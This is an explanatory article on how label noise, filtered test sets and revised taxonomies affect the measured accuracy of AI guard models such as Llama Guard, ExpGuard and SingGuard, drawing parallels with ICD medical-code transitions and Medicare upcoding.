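Some developers remove disputed items from their data. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EXPGUARD*, built a guard model for finance, healthcare and law. Another language model wrote most of the specialist prompts, and three models from different companies assigned each prompt to one of 13 harm categories or labelled it harmless. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least two of the three models chose the same category. Mo and colleagues instead sent GuardZoo's disputed samples to human annotators.

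All three models agreed on 64.3% of the 26,460 specialist prompts, and two of the three agreed on another 30.9%. The researchers discarded the remaining 4.8%. They discarded 8.3% of the healthcare prompts (839 of 10,120) and 2.0% of the finance prompts. They also removed prompts whose final label contradicted the purpose they were created for.

This gives cleaner labels, but it makes the test easier than real use. An operator can't discard a patient's question just because three models would disagree about its category. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of the prompts the filter keeps and 60% of those it removes. Its test accuracy will be 95%, but if users send both kinds in the same proportions as the original prompts, its accuracy in use will be 93.3% overall and 92.1% in healthcare. The error rate in healthcare would then be 7.9%, more than one and a half times the 5% in the test.

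The 60% is invented, and the true effect could be smaller or larger. The filter drops some prompts that all three models label unsafe but assign to different categories. These may be easy for ExpGuard, which only classifies text as safe or unsafe, but a classifier that has to name the category would lose more accuracy. The discarded share may also understate the problem, because a model wrote these prompts to be either harmful or harmless, while real users write many requests that fall in between.

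### When the reference label is wrong

Filtering also leaves some wrong labels in place. Their effect on a test score is easiest to calculate when there are only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose a classifier is actually correct on 95% of items, the reference labels are correct on 90%, and the two kinds of error are independent. The table shows the average result for 1,000 items.

| | Reference label is right | Reference label is wrong |
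|---|---|---|
| Classifier is right | 855, scored as right | 95, scored as wrong |
| Classifier is wrong | 45, scored as wrong | 5, scored as right |

The test counts an item as right whenever the classifier matches the reference label. This happens if both are right, or if both are wrong, because with two labels there is only one wrong answer to give. With a for the classifier's true accuracy and r for the share of reference labels that are right:

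measured accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r) = 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

A classifier that is right 95% of the time therefore scores 86% on the test. Of the 140 apparent mistakes, 95 are mistakes in the reference labels, so a developer who changed the classifier to match the labels on all 140 would introduce more errors than they fixed. Even a perfect classifier would score only 90%. The test also understates the difference between classifiers. One that is right 90% of the time would score 82%, so a real gap of five points would shrink to four.

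If the quality of the labels is known and the errors really are independent, the formula can be reversed:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + r − 1) / (2r − 1) = (0.86 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.95

Wrong labels distort a classifier's measured performance more when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and labellers get 10% wrong, among safe and unsafe requests alike. They will correctly mark 45 requests as unsafe, but they will also mark 95 safe ones as unsafe. A perfect classifier would flag the 50 unsafe requests and match only 45 of the 140 labelled unsafe, so its measured recall would be 32%. Real labellers probably make fewer mistakes on plainly harmless requests, so the effect would usually be smaller, but low measured recall on a rare harm may still be due more to wrong labels than to the classifier.

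### When labeller and classifier make the same mistakes

Independence is often a poor assumption. A sarcastic or technical request may mislead both the labeller and the classifier, and a classifier trained on a labeller's work will pick up that labeller's habits. In general:

measured accuracy = 1 − classifier error − label error + 2 × (share of items where both are wrong)

If the classifier is wrong on 5% of items, the labels are wrong on 10%, and these errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of items, which gives the 86%. If the classifier's errors all fall on mislabelled items, both are wrong on 5%, and the score rises to 95%. If the errors never coincide, the score falls to 85%.

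Shared mistakes can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. A classifier that copied every error in the reference labels would score 100% despite being right only 90% of the time. A better classifier, right 95% of the time and with independent errors, would score 86%. An operator who trusted the test would choose the worse one. Reversing the formula wouldn't reveal this, because it assumes that the classifier's errors are independent of the labels' errors.

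ExpGuard's results show how hard this is to rule out. Its F1 on the specialist test prompts was 93.3%, compared with 84.4% for WildGuard, the next best general model. But the three models that labelled the test had also labelled the specialist prompts in ExpGuard's training data, so some of its lead may come from reproducing their labelling habits. It may also handle technical language better, as its developers intended.

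Choi and colleagues had people with banking experience check the labels in the finance part of the test, where ExpGuard also led by a wide margin. The experts agreed very closely with the models, with a kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses. This is evidence that the finance labels are sound. But the experts were reviewing the models' labels, and reviewers may overlook a mistake they would not have made themselves. The check also didn't cover healthcare, where the models disagreed most.

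Lambros and Wilson guarded against this with blind labelling. Their reviewer read each incident and recorded a judgment before seeing how the three models had voted, then made a final decision. The method prevents the reviewer from simply accepting the models' answer, and comparing the two judgments would show how often the models changed the reviewer's mind. It can't prevent a person and a model from being misled by the same ambiguous text.

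## What happens when the taxonomy is revised?

A label is correct only under the version of the list it came from, even if every expert accepts it. Medicine changes, governments want to count new things, and people find new ways to misuse AI systems, so maintainers have to revise their lists. A revision can split a category, merge several into one, move material between categories, add a category for something the old list ignored, or keep a category's name but change the rule for what belongs in it. After such changes, some old labels have no single equivalent on the new list.

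### The American switch to ICD-10-CM

On October 1, 2015, American hospitals and doctors switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM. For cancer in the upper outer part of a woman's breast, ICD-9-CM had one code, 174.4. ICD-10-CM has three: C50.411 for the right breast, C50.412 for the left, and C50.419 if the record doesn't state the side.

The federal agencies responsible for the coding guidelines also published tables, the General Equivalence Mappings, that list the closest equivalents of each code in both directions. Converting new codes to old ones is easy here, since all three become 174.4. Converting old codes to new ones is harder because 174.4 doesn't record which breast was affected, so a program can safely choose only C50.419 unless someone checks the chart. A hospital that converted its old records this way would seem to have had no cancers of this kind in the left breast before October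 2015.

Many mappings are messier than this. Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues (2019), in *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10*, describe a study of 24,008 diagnoses billed to the Illinois Medicaid program. In that study, 36% of the mappings from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM were classed as convoluted, meaning ambiguous or complex. For hospital procedures, 55% were convoluted and another 5% of the old codes had no equivalent.

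Coders slowed down at first. In an analysis of 157,248 inpatient records, coding took an average of 43.7 minutes per record in October 2015 and 40.4 minutes the following February, when productivity was still 20% lower than in an earlier ICD-9 sample. By July 2016 the average had fallen to about 37 minutes. At one eye clinic, the coder was back to normal speed within a year. Insurers refused almost twice as many of the clinic's charges for coding reasons, but its total revenue didn't change.

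The effect on accuracy is much less certain, because most of the evidence is people's impressions. Of 38 billing companies surveyed, 14 reported no change in accuracy, 11 reported an improvement and 9 reported a decline. In another survey, of 156 coding professionals, 18 thought accuracy had risen, by 25% on average, and 42 thought it had fallen, by 13% on average. Kusnoor and colleagues found no reliable comparison of accuracy before and after the switch.

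The switch also disrupted disease statistics. In Medicare's hospital data, recorded psychoses rose by 10.9% in the last quarter of 2015, and recorded disturbances of heart rhythm fell by 8.9%. Patients' health is very unlikely to have changed so abruptly just as the codes did. But as Kusnoor and colleagues point out, researchers have generally not established whether such changes come from the mapping, from coding errors or from the new codes themselves. Among a million patients of the Veterans Affairs health system, however, most of 34 chronic conditions were recorded about as often as before, so an analyst can't apply one correction to every disease.

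### Coding the same records twice

The usual repair is dual coding, in which coders assign both old and new codes to the same records. The patients are identical, so any difference in the totals must come from the lists or from the people who applied them. Statisticians summarize the difference for each disease as a comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = cases counted under the new list / cases counted under the old list

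Suppose a sample of deaths is coded under both the old and new lists, and 1,000 are attributed to a certain disease under the old list and 1,200 under the new one, a ratio of 1.2. Official statistics then show 500 deaths from the disease in the last year of the old list and 610 in the first year of the new one, an apparent rise of 22%. Multiplying the 500 by 1.2 gives 600, so the real rise is probably under 2%.

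The United States moved its death statistics to ICD-10 in 1999, well before hospitals changed. To estimate the effect, researchers classified about 1.85 million deaths from 1996, or 80% of that year's total, under both the old and new rules. The five leading causes of death stayed the same. But pneumonia and influenza changed places with diabetes, and Alzheimer's disease entered the top ten in eighth place, pushing out chronic liver disease.

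Recorded maternal deaths rose by 13% between 1998 and 1999, partly because ICD-10 led coders to count more "indirect" deaths, which typically result from an illness that pregnancy made worse. The rise was no longer statistically significant once researchers applied the comparability ratio.

A comparability ratio can correct a total but not an individual record. A ratio of 1.2 can adjust a count from 1,000 to 1,200, but it doesn't identify which 200 extra people had the disease. The ratio also goes out of date if the mix of cases changes, because the new rules may affect some kinds of patient more than others.

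### Codes built from parts

The newest version, ICD-11, took effect internationally in January 2022 and changes how coders record detail by letting them combine codes. A search for "left breast cancer" in the World Health Organization's coding tool returns 2C6Z&XK8G, where 2C6Z is the stem code for the disease and XK8G adds the side. If 500 diseases each had three possible sides and four possible levels of severity, a list with one code per combination would need 6,000 codes, while a coder could build all of them from 507 parts. The list's maintainers can then add a new detail once instead of splitting hundreds of codes.

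*Field testing a new ICD coding system* describes a Canadian study in which six coders used a 2018 draft of ICD-11 to recode 2,896 hospital charts that already had ICD-10 codes. The coders first had 20 hours of classes and 40 hours of practice. The old and new codes matched completely for 69.5% of the 2,018 main conditions compared, partly for 16.8% and not at all for 13.7%.

Some partial matches differ only in detail, such as cancer of the prostate in ICD-10 and a particular type of prostate cancer in ICD-11. But another pairs a kidney stone with a stone in the ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder. Different people had assigned the original codes, so some mismatches probably come from disagreement between coders rather than the revision. To separate the two causes, researchers would need some charts that two people had coded under the same version.

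The coders reached a kappa of 0.88 after training, but only for broad parent codes, such as heart attack without the type. This figure doesn't measure whether they built the detailed codes the same way. Their average time per chart fell from 23.6 to 9.9 minutes, partly because patients at the later hospitals had shorter stays.

*Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial in China, in which 56 of 59 recruited hospitals used ICD-11 for two months and coded 3.7 million diagnoses. The accuracy figures come from an exam that staff took after a two-day online course. For the analysis, the researchers randomly chose one participant from each of 58 hospitals and scored that person's answers on 25 short cases.

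These coders chose the right stem code 92.2% of the time and got the whole answer right 82.9% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among coders after correcting for chance, was 0.79. Combining codes made the task harder. Accuracy was 91.4% on the seven cases that needed no combined codes and 79.1% on the 18 that did, and alpha fell from 0.85 to 0.76.

The hardest example was hearing loss caused by a normal dose of the antibiotic gentamicin, which needed codes for the harm, its cause and how it came about. Of 58 coders, 47 coded the harm correctly, but only 30 (51.7%) got all three parts right. The other 17 got one of the remaining parts wrong or left it out. Across the exam, two-thirds of the errors in combining codes were omissions.

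Real records would probably be harder to code than exam cases, and the pilot used leading hospitals with good computer systems. Earlier, smaller studies of ICD-11 found accuracy of 71.6% and 74.2%. Another found an alpha of 0.67 for the first four characters of the code and 0.25 for the full code.

During the pilot, hospitals reported ICD-10 and ICD-11 codes for the same patients, but their software couldn't record a different main condition for each version. When the two versions' rules conflicted, coders followed ICD-10. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, researchers could therefore overlook how ICD-11 changes the choice of main condition.

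Harm taxonomies could also combine tags. A labeller could give the deepfake that spreads political lies one tag for its content, one for the attacker's purpose and one for the medium, instead of choosing among three overlapping categories. The Chinese results suggest that labellers would often leave a tag out, which leads to a wrong decision if the rule for that item depends on the missing tag.

### From six categories to fourteen

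Harm taxonomies have changed much faster than the ICD. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023 with six categories. Llama Guard 2, released a few months later, had eleven, and Llama Guard 3 had fourteen. Llama Guard 4 also has fourteen, according to NVIDIA, which offers it to developers. Thirteen of these follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, and Meta added the other for attempts to abuse tools that run code.

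The table compares the definitions in the first and fourth versions. The middle column gives the number of prompts Meta's staff had labelled for each original category.

| Category in version 1 | Labelled prompts | Where its content belongs in version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 1,750 | Violent crimes; hate; non-violent crimes (threats and intimidation) |
| Sexual content | 283 | Sexual content; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation |
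| Guns and illegal weapons | 166 | Non-violent crimes (unlicensed firearms); indiscriminate weapons |
| Regulated or controlled substances | 566 | Non-violent crimes |
| Suicide and self-harm | 89 | Suicide and self-harm, under a different rule |
| Criminal planning | 3,915 | Mainly violent crimes (kidnapping) and non-violent crimes (theft, arson) |

Meta split some categories and merged others. Guns and chemical weapons used to share a category, but a developer can now block help with nerve gas and apply a different rule to firearms. Material from four of the six old categories now falls under non-violent crimes, which also lists hacking, so a thief's request to break into the clinic's patient portal now clearly belongs there.

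The codes also changed meaning. In Llama Guard 2, S10 stood for suicide and self-harm. Llama Guard 3 inserted defamation at S5 and moved each later category down by one, so S10 became hate. If an operator's software showed a helpline whenever the model output S10, and the operator upgraded the model without updating that software, people posting hate would see the helpline and people in crisis would not.

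MLCommons has changed its own list too. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) defined 13 categories but had tests for only seven. The untested ones included privacy, elections and specialized advice. The benchmark's 2025 successor, AILUMINATE, has 12 categories. Elections no longer have their own category, and electoral advice comes under specialized advice.

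Llama Guard 4 still has an elections category, which covers factually incorrect information about voting. If AILUMINATE's raters accept a disclaimer on voting advice, as they do on other specialized advice, an answer that gives the wrong polling date but suggests checking with the authorities would pass AILUMINATE and violate Llama Guard 4's policy.

### Old examples, thresholds and scores

A developer who wants to train on the old weapons examples has to sort them again. Without Meta's test data, about 125 of the 166 weapons prompts remain for training. If a third of those concerned chemical or biological weapons, the new category for indiscriminate weapons would start with about 40 examples. The old label alone doesn't show which examples those are, much as the code 174.4 doesn't show whether a breast cancer was on the left or the right.

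The self-harm category kept its name, but its definition changed. Under version 1, even a supportive reply to a suicidal user counted as unsafe if it lacked a link to health resources. Version 4 covers answers that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm, so the same reply should now be safe. A developer who reused the old labels because the names matched would train the new model on the old rule.

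Some researchers prefer to relabel everything. Mo and colleagues did so for GuardZoo because they judged that mapping the old labels directly to their own categories would introduce mismatches and noise.

Still, much of what a model learns about harmful text under an old list seems to carry over to new definitions. Inan and colleagues retrained the original Llama Guard on ToxicChat, which has its own definition of harmful content. With 20% of the training examples, Llama Guard did about as well as its underlying language model did with all of them.

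Splitting a category can let a message past a threshold that used to block it, even if the message's total score for harmful content stays the same. Suppose a classifier divides a total score of 1 among its categories, and an operator blocks any message that scores at least 0.5 in a harmful category. A message that scores 0.6 in a combined "violence and hate" category is blocked. After the category is split, the same message might score 0.3 for violent crimes and 0.3 for hate, and the system would let it through. The operator could compare the sum of the two scores with the old threshold, or test a new threshold for each category.

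Llama Guard avoids this problem because its threshold applies to the probability of the word "unsafe" rather than to a category. But a longer list of categories changes what counts as unsafe, so a threshold that produced few false alarms with six categories may produce many more once the model also checks for defamation and copyright violations.

Average scores change as well. Suppose a model has an F1 of 0.80 on hate and 0.80 on weapons, so its equal-weight average is 0.80. The developer then splits weapons into firearms, where F1 is 0.82, and chemical weapons, a rare category where it is 0.40. The average falls to 0.67, although the model's answers are the same.

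Meta reports Llama Guard 4's results as an equal-weight average over 13 categories. On English text, the model caught 69% of violations, four percentage points more than Llama Guard 3, and wrongly flagged 11% of safe answers, three points fewer. The comparison is fair because both models were tested on the same data under nearly the same list of categories. Meta published no comparison with other companies' models because their developers had usually trained them under different policies.

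Matching category names wouldn't be enough to make such a comparison fair. Inan and colleagues note that two lists with identical categories can still differ in what content they allow. Definitions can also change within a single document. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra system card on September 3, 2026, and six days later changed the naming and substance of a section on models that reason about how they will be graded. A citation of that section is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the date of the version used.

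MLCommons handles old scores more strictly than health statisticians do. Under the rules set out by Vidgen and colleagues, a developer who publishes a result from a retired version must label it "obsolete" and warn readers not to use it for safety decisions. This is reasonable for a benchmark, because anyone with access to the model can run the new test.

An operator's logs are harder to replace, so dual coding would help. Before switching lists, the operator could label a sample of 1,000 recent requests under both. If 40 counted as violence and hate under the old list and 50 count as violent crimes or hate under the new one, the comparability ratio is 1.25. The monthly count would then be expected to rise by a quarter even if users behave as before.

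### Rules supplied at run time

A developer can avoid some retraining by using a model that reads the current policy along with each item, as gpt-oss-safeguard does. Early results were modest. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. The area was 0.837 with Llama Guard's own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and 0.872 when the prompt also included a few examples of each category. These scores are only for telling safe from unsafe content, and scores for naming the right category were lower.

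In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model follows a changed rule. Their guard model, also called SingGuard and developed at Ant Group, takes a set of written rules and can check content against each rule in turn before giving a verdict. They paired content with new sets of rules, some of which changed the correct label. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for an ordinary model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and for SingGuard in its slowest and most careful mode.

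| Effect of the new rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content stays unsafe, but under a new rule | 52.4 | 75.8 |
| Safe content stays safe | 94.4 | 91.6 |
| Unsafe content becomes safe | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Safe content becomes unsafe | 38.0 | 57.0 |
| Average | 64.7 | 74.2 |

SingGuard is clearly better than the ordinary model at following new rules. Assuming the four situations are equally common, it caught 66% of violations compared with 45%, while false alarms rose only from 16% to 18%. But when a new rule prohibited what the standard rules allowed, SingGuard still missed 43% of violations. When the new rules permitted what used to be unsafe, it wrongly flagged 28% of cases, slightly more than the ordinary model did. Both models apparently still applied their old definition of harm in many cases.

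Careful checking in the slow mode also took longer, at 7.28 seconds per item compared with 0.43 seconds for a quick verdict. A mixed mode, which reasons at length only when the quick verdict is uncertain, took 0.67 seconds and was almost as accurate as the slow mode, averaging 73.8%.

A policy supplied at run time also has to be clear. Bai and colleagues warn that ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting rules can still lead to inconsistent verdicts. A developer can rewrite a rule in five minutes, but measuring how well the model follows it requires new examples that people have labelled under the new wording.

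### A new expert for each new harm

RouteGuard, which divides the work among specialist classifiers, offers another way to expand a taxonomy. A developer trains a small new classifier for the new kind of harm and updates the router, but leaves the existing classifiers unchanged.

Mo and colleagues simulated taxonomy revision by introducing RouteGuard's five areas one at a time. For comparison, they retrained single guard models of three sizes each time they added an area. The single models got worse at naming categories after retraining, as neural networks often do on old tasks when they learn new ones. RouteGuard kept more of its overall performance.

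However, the comparison probably favours RouteGuard. At each step, Mo and colleagues updated the router with a 20% sample of the data from all the areas available so far, but they seem to have trained the single models only on the new area. A single model also trained on a fifth of the old examples might have forgotten much less. Mo and colleagues describe the experiment as a practical setting that assumes access to some older data. A developer who has deleted old conversations for privacy reasons might not have any.

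The experiment also tested only additions. Each new area came with its own categories and took no material from an existing expert, but real revisions often move material from one category to another. Suppose a developer moves eating disorders out of self-harm and into a new category with a more permissive rule, and trains a new expert for it. The unchanged old expert will still label those conversations as self-harm. If the router sends a conversation to both experts, the system will report both categories, and an operator who blocks self-harm will block the conversation under the old rule. To prevent this, the developer has to relabel the old expert's examples and retrain it, or train the router to stop sending it such conversations.

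## What happens to codes when someone is paid for them?

Random coding errors should raise a hospital's payment about as often as they lower it. If an audit finds that most errors raised it, money has probably influenced the codes, even if nobody can show what a particular coder was thinking.

### One stay, two payments

Suppose an 82-year-old man spends four days in hospital with pneumonia. On the first night he is drowsy and doesn't know where he is, but his mind is clear by the next afternoon. If the doctor writes "altered mental status", the coder enters a symptom code that leaves the payment unchanged. If the doctor writes "metabolic encephalopathy", meaning that an illness elsewhere in the body has disturbed the brain, the coder enters a major complication and Medicare puts the stay in a higher-paying DRG. With invented weights of 0.7 and 1.3 and Medicare's base rate of $7,277, the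 hospital receives $5,094 for the first version and $9,460 for the second, although its costs are the same.

Suppose the hospital records twice as many cases of encephalopathy as it did five years ago. Its patients may be sicker. Its doctors may have seen as many confused patients before but only recently started writing the diagnosis down. Or they may be writing it for patients who were merely sleepy, which leads to upcoding. The codes look the same under all three explanations, so researchers need other evidence to tell which is right.

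### Evidence from hospitals

Donald Simborg named the problem "DRG creep" in a 1981 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, two years before Medicare began paying hospitals by DRG. He warned that hospitals would shift their reported cases towards better-paid groups, because small differences in wording that hardly affect a patient's care could greatly change the bill.

Hsia and colleagues checked the codes hospitals submitted to Medicare in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Coding for Medicare Patients under the Prospective-Payment System* (1988). Specialists recoded 7,050 records from 239 hospitals, dating from late 1984 and early 1985, and found that 20.8% had the wrong diagnosis-related group, which sets the payment. Of these errors, 61.7% favoured the hospital, so Medicare overpaid for about 13% of stays and underpaid for about 8%.

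Sicker patients can't explain that imbalance, because the auditors compared each bill with the patient's own chart. Nor can fuller notes, since they would have supported the higher code. But the audit doesn't show whether the errors were deliberate, because a coder who honestly resolved every doubtful case in the employer's favour would produce the same pattern.

When Hsia's team repeated the audit on stays from 1988, the error rate had fallen to 14.7% and only 50.7% of the errors favoured the hospital, which is about what chance would produce. This is good evidence that coders had stopped favouring hospitals when they read the charts. It is weaker evidence that the charts themselves were accurate, because if a doctor writes "encephalopathy" for a sleepy patient, the record supports the code and the auditor will probably accept it.

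Silverman and Skinner's *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (2004) looks for upcoding in the totals, by tracking how often hospitals put patients with pneumonia and similar infections in the highest-paying DRG. Between 1989 and 1996, that share rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit. Pneumonia patients are unlikely to have become so much sicker at one kind of hospital than at another. But for-profit owners may have been quicker to train doctors to write complete notes, so some of the difference could come from more accurate coding.

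*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) uses a change in Medicare's rules as a cleaner test. Many DRGs came in pairs, and a patient qualified for the better-paid one by having a complication or being at least 70. In 1988 Medicare dropped the age rule, which moved older patients without complications to the lower-paid group. When Medicare recalculated the prices, the price gap between the two groups widened, much more for some pairs than for others.

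Dafny found that hospitals moved more patients into the higher-paying group where the payment gap had widened most, and that for-profit hospitals responded especially strongly. There is no reason to expect patients to become sicker in proportion to a price change. The study found little sign that hospitals admitted more of these patients, and none that they treated them more intensively. These results show that the price affected the codes, though better note-taking could explain part of the response.

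In *What Explains DRG Upcoding in Neonatology?* (2015), Jürges and Köberlein could rule out better note-taking because they studied German birth weights, which hospitals record for every baby. Payment for premature babies in Germany has depended partly on weight since 2003. It jumps at eight thresholds, so a hospital could gain by recording a 1,510-gram baby as 1,490 grams. True weights vary smoothly, so an excess of recorded weights just below a threshold and a shortage just above it show that somebody has changed the numbers.

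They estimated that hospitals had falsely recorded the weights of at least 12,000 babies as below a payment threshold and gained more than €100 million. Hospitals did this more often where the payment jump was larger. They also did it more often for babies who were likely to need expensive care, so some staff may have recorded a false weight to make up for a price they considered too low for a very ill child.

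More recent American evidence points the same way but is less conclusive. *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin 2024) studied five states from 2011 to 2019. It counts legal practices as well as fraud as upcoding, because both can leave a DRG with healthier, cheaper patients than the payer expected when it set the price. *Association of Medicare Enrollment With Increased Inpatient Coding Intensity* (2026) found that hospitals coded the same people's stays more intensely after they turned 65 and had Medicare than before, when they had other insurance or none. Comparing the same people removes lasting differences between patients, but everyone was older at the later stay, so illness may explain some of the increase.

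### Insurers that earn more for sicker members

Americans on Medicare can choose between traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, and Medicare Advantage, in which it pays a private insurer a risk-adjusted amount for each member. In traditional Medicare, a doctor's payment for an office visit depends mainly on the service, so the doctor has little reason to list every chronic illness. A Medicare Advantage insurer has a strong reason to make sure these illnesses are listed, because recorded diagnoses can raise its payment.

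MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) gives the example of an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes. His insurer would have received $8,010 for him in 2022, or $11,630 (45% more) if it had also reported vascular disease.

Comparing risk scores in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare could be misleading, because sicker people might prefer one of them. Geruso and Layton avoided this problem in *Upcoding: Evidence from Medicare on Squishy Risk Adjustment* (2020) by looking at the average risk score of everyone on Medicare in a county. Suppose a tenth of them switch from traditional Medicare to Medicare Advantage. Switching doesn't change the group's overall health, so its average risk score shouldn't change either. If the average rises by 0.6%, the switchers' scores must have risen by about 6%. Geruso and Layton estimated that Medicare Advantage members had risk scores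 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare.

That difference includes accurate diagnoses that doctors in traditional Medicare had left out. These diagnoses can still cause overpayment, because Medicare prices each diagnosis using traditional Medicare's incomplete records. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients in traditional Medicare have a condition that raises their yearly cost from $10,000 to $15,000, but doctors record it for only 100 of them. The 900 patients without the code then cost $10,556 on average, because 100 of them have the condition. Medicare would set the basic payment at $10,556 and add $4,444 for the condition.

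If an insurer with 1,000 identical members recorded all 200 cases, it would receive $11.44 million, although its members would cost traditional Medicare $11 million. Every code would be correct, so an auditor who checked the charts would find nothing wrong, but Medicare would still pay 4% too much.

Medical records and laboratory results can show whether members are really sicker. MedPAC describes a study that used them to measure how common five conditions were in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare. Only diabetes was more common in Medicare Advantage. AJMC (2025) reported that the similar rates for the other four suggest that coding, rather than illness, may be driving the higher payments. Those four included obesity and chronic kidney disease. In another study cited by MedPAC, insurers reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate (stage 3) kidney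 disease 56% more often.

In a working paper on doctors who joined corporate primary care practices, Medicare Advantage members' risk scores were 25% higher two years after their doctor joined and 35% higher after five years. But the members didn't use more care, and risk scores based on their prescriptions didn't rise. If they had become that much sicker, they would almost certainly have needed more treatment.

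### How much Medicare overpays

In its March 2026 report, MedPAC projects that Medicare will pay insurers $76 billion (14%) more in 2026 than the same people would have cost in traditional Medicare. Coding intensity adds $22 billion and favourable selection adds $57 billion. Without both, payments would be about $3 billion lower than in traditional Medicare.

Favourable selection happens when people who join Medicare Advantage cost less than their risk scores predict. Two people with the same diagnoses have the same score, but one may see a doctor every month and the other only when something hurts. If people like the second are more likely to join, the insurer profits even if every code is right. A crackdown on upcoding would therefore remove less than half of the $76 billion.

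MedPAC estimates that in 2026, Medicare Advantage enrollees' risk scores will be about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. A legally required 5.9% cut reduces the difference to about 4%, which produces the $22 billion. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) attributes $28 billion to coding in 2026, but MedPAC's report lists that figure for 2025.

Insurers differ widely in how intensely they code. In 2024, average scores at the ten largest ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare's level to about 20% above it. Across the whole market, eight insurers were more than 20% above it. About half of all insurers, with 16% of the members, gained less from coding than the 5.9% cut took away. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* estimates that coding brought in $33 billion of extra revenue in 2021,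 of which $13.9 billion went to UnitedHealth. Kaiser Permanente, another large insurer, coded only slightly more intensely than traditional Medicare.

These differences affect competition, because insurers can spend much of the extra money on benefits such as dental care. MedPAC illustrates this with three imaginary plans whose members each cost $900 a month. A plan with an average quality rating and a risk score of 0.97 gets $15 per member each month for extra benefits. A plan with the top rating and the same risk score gets $49. A third plan has an average rating but codes more diagnoses, which raises its score to 1.03, and it gets $52, slightly more than the top-rated plan.

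Insurers find many of the extra diagnoses through health risk assessments and chart reviews. In a health risk assessment, a clinician asks a member about their health, often at a yearly check-up or home visit. In a chart review, staff search existing medical records for conditions the doctor didn't report. MedPAC found 5.7 million diagnoses from 2022 that appeared only in health risk assessments, with no sign that anyone had treated the condition that year, and 9 million that appeared only in chart reviews. Together, the two methods brought insurers about $34 billion in 2023 and accounted for about half of all coding intensity.

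### Why the estimates disagree

In January 2026, Albanese and three colleagues at CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, published *An Updated Analysis of Coding Pattern Differences in Medicare Advantage*. They estimated that a coding difference of 1.5% to 2% remains after the 5.9% cut. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, contrasts this with MedPAC's earlier estimate of 10% and calls the gap a sign of major flaws in MedPAC's methods.

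The two estimates mostly measure different things. Between 2024 and 2026, Medicare moved from version 24 (V24) of its risk adjustment model to version 28 (V28). Under V28, it pays for fewer of the diagnoses that insurers tend to over-report. Albanese and colleagues used diagnoses from 2022 to calculate what insurers would have received if V28 had already applied. The 10% is the difference under V24, the version in effect that year.

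| Estimate by | Payment year | Model | Difference left after the 5.9% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPAC and CMS | 2022 | V24 | 10% |
| CMS | 2022 | V28, hypothetically | 1.5–2% |
| MedPAC | 2024 | One-third V28, two-thirds V24 | 8% |
| MedPAC | 2026, projected | V28 | 4% |

*MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (Health Affairs Forefront, 2026), whose authors include a former vice chair of MedPAC, points out that CMS and MedPAC used the same method. The remaining gap between CMS's 2% and MedPAC's 4% comes largely from the four years between the estimates, since coding intensity usually grows. MedPAC assumes growth of 0.7 percentage points a year. Adding four years of that to the CMS figure gives 4.3% to 4.8%, close to MedPAC's estimate.

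The CMS figure also assumes that insurers would have reported the same diagnoses under V28 as they did under V24. *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) argues that the figure therefore probably overstates the new model's benefit, because insurers and doctors can look for other diagnoses that the model still pays for.

An earlier industry argument is weaker. *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), from the insurers' trade association AHIP, says that CMS rebutted MedPAC by keeping the cut at 5.9% for 2026. But 5.9% is the legal minimum, and CMS has never gone above the minimum, whatever the estimates were at the time.

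Critics have a better case against the method's assumption that people who match on age, sex, Medicaid status and whether they live in an institution are equally healthy in both programs. The method counts any difference in their risk scores as coding. MedPAC (2026) acknowledges this assumption in a research poster. If Medicare Advantage members are sicker than others of the same age and sex, the method will overstate coding intensity. This can't explain the dispute with CMS, which made the same assumption, but it could make both estimates too high.

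The laboratory results suggest that any such error is small, except for diabetes. MedPAC's *Estimating Medicare Advantage coding intensity and favorable selection* (2024) compares the method with an older one that followed matched groups of people over time, and the results were similar. Several recent studies using other methods produced slightly higher estimates than MedPAC's. One followed people who switched from traditional Medicare and put coding intensity at 18.6% in 2021, before the cut.

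MedPAC's projections are less certain than its estimates for past years. In March 2025 it projected coding intensity of 16.4% for that year, before the cut. A year later it lowered the figure to 12.5% because V28 had reduced scores more than expected and growth had slowed. The 4% projected for 2026 could change as much once the data arrive.

### Cutting every score by the same amount

Medicare's oldest remedy for coding intensity is to reduce all Medicare Advantage risk scores by the same percentage. The cut began at 3.4% in 2010 and reached 5.9% in 2018. It saves money, but it hardly weakens the incentive to add another diagnosis.

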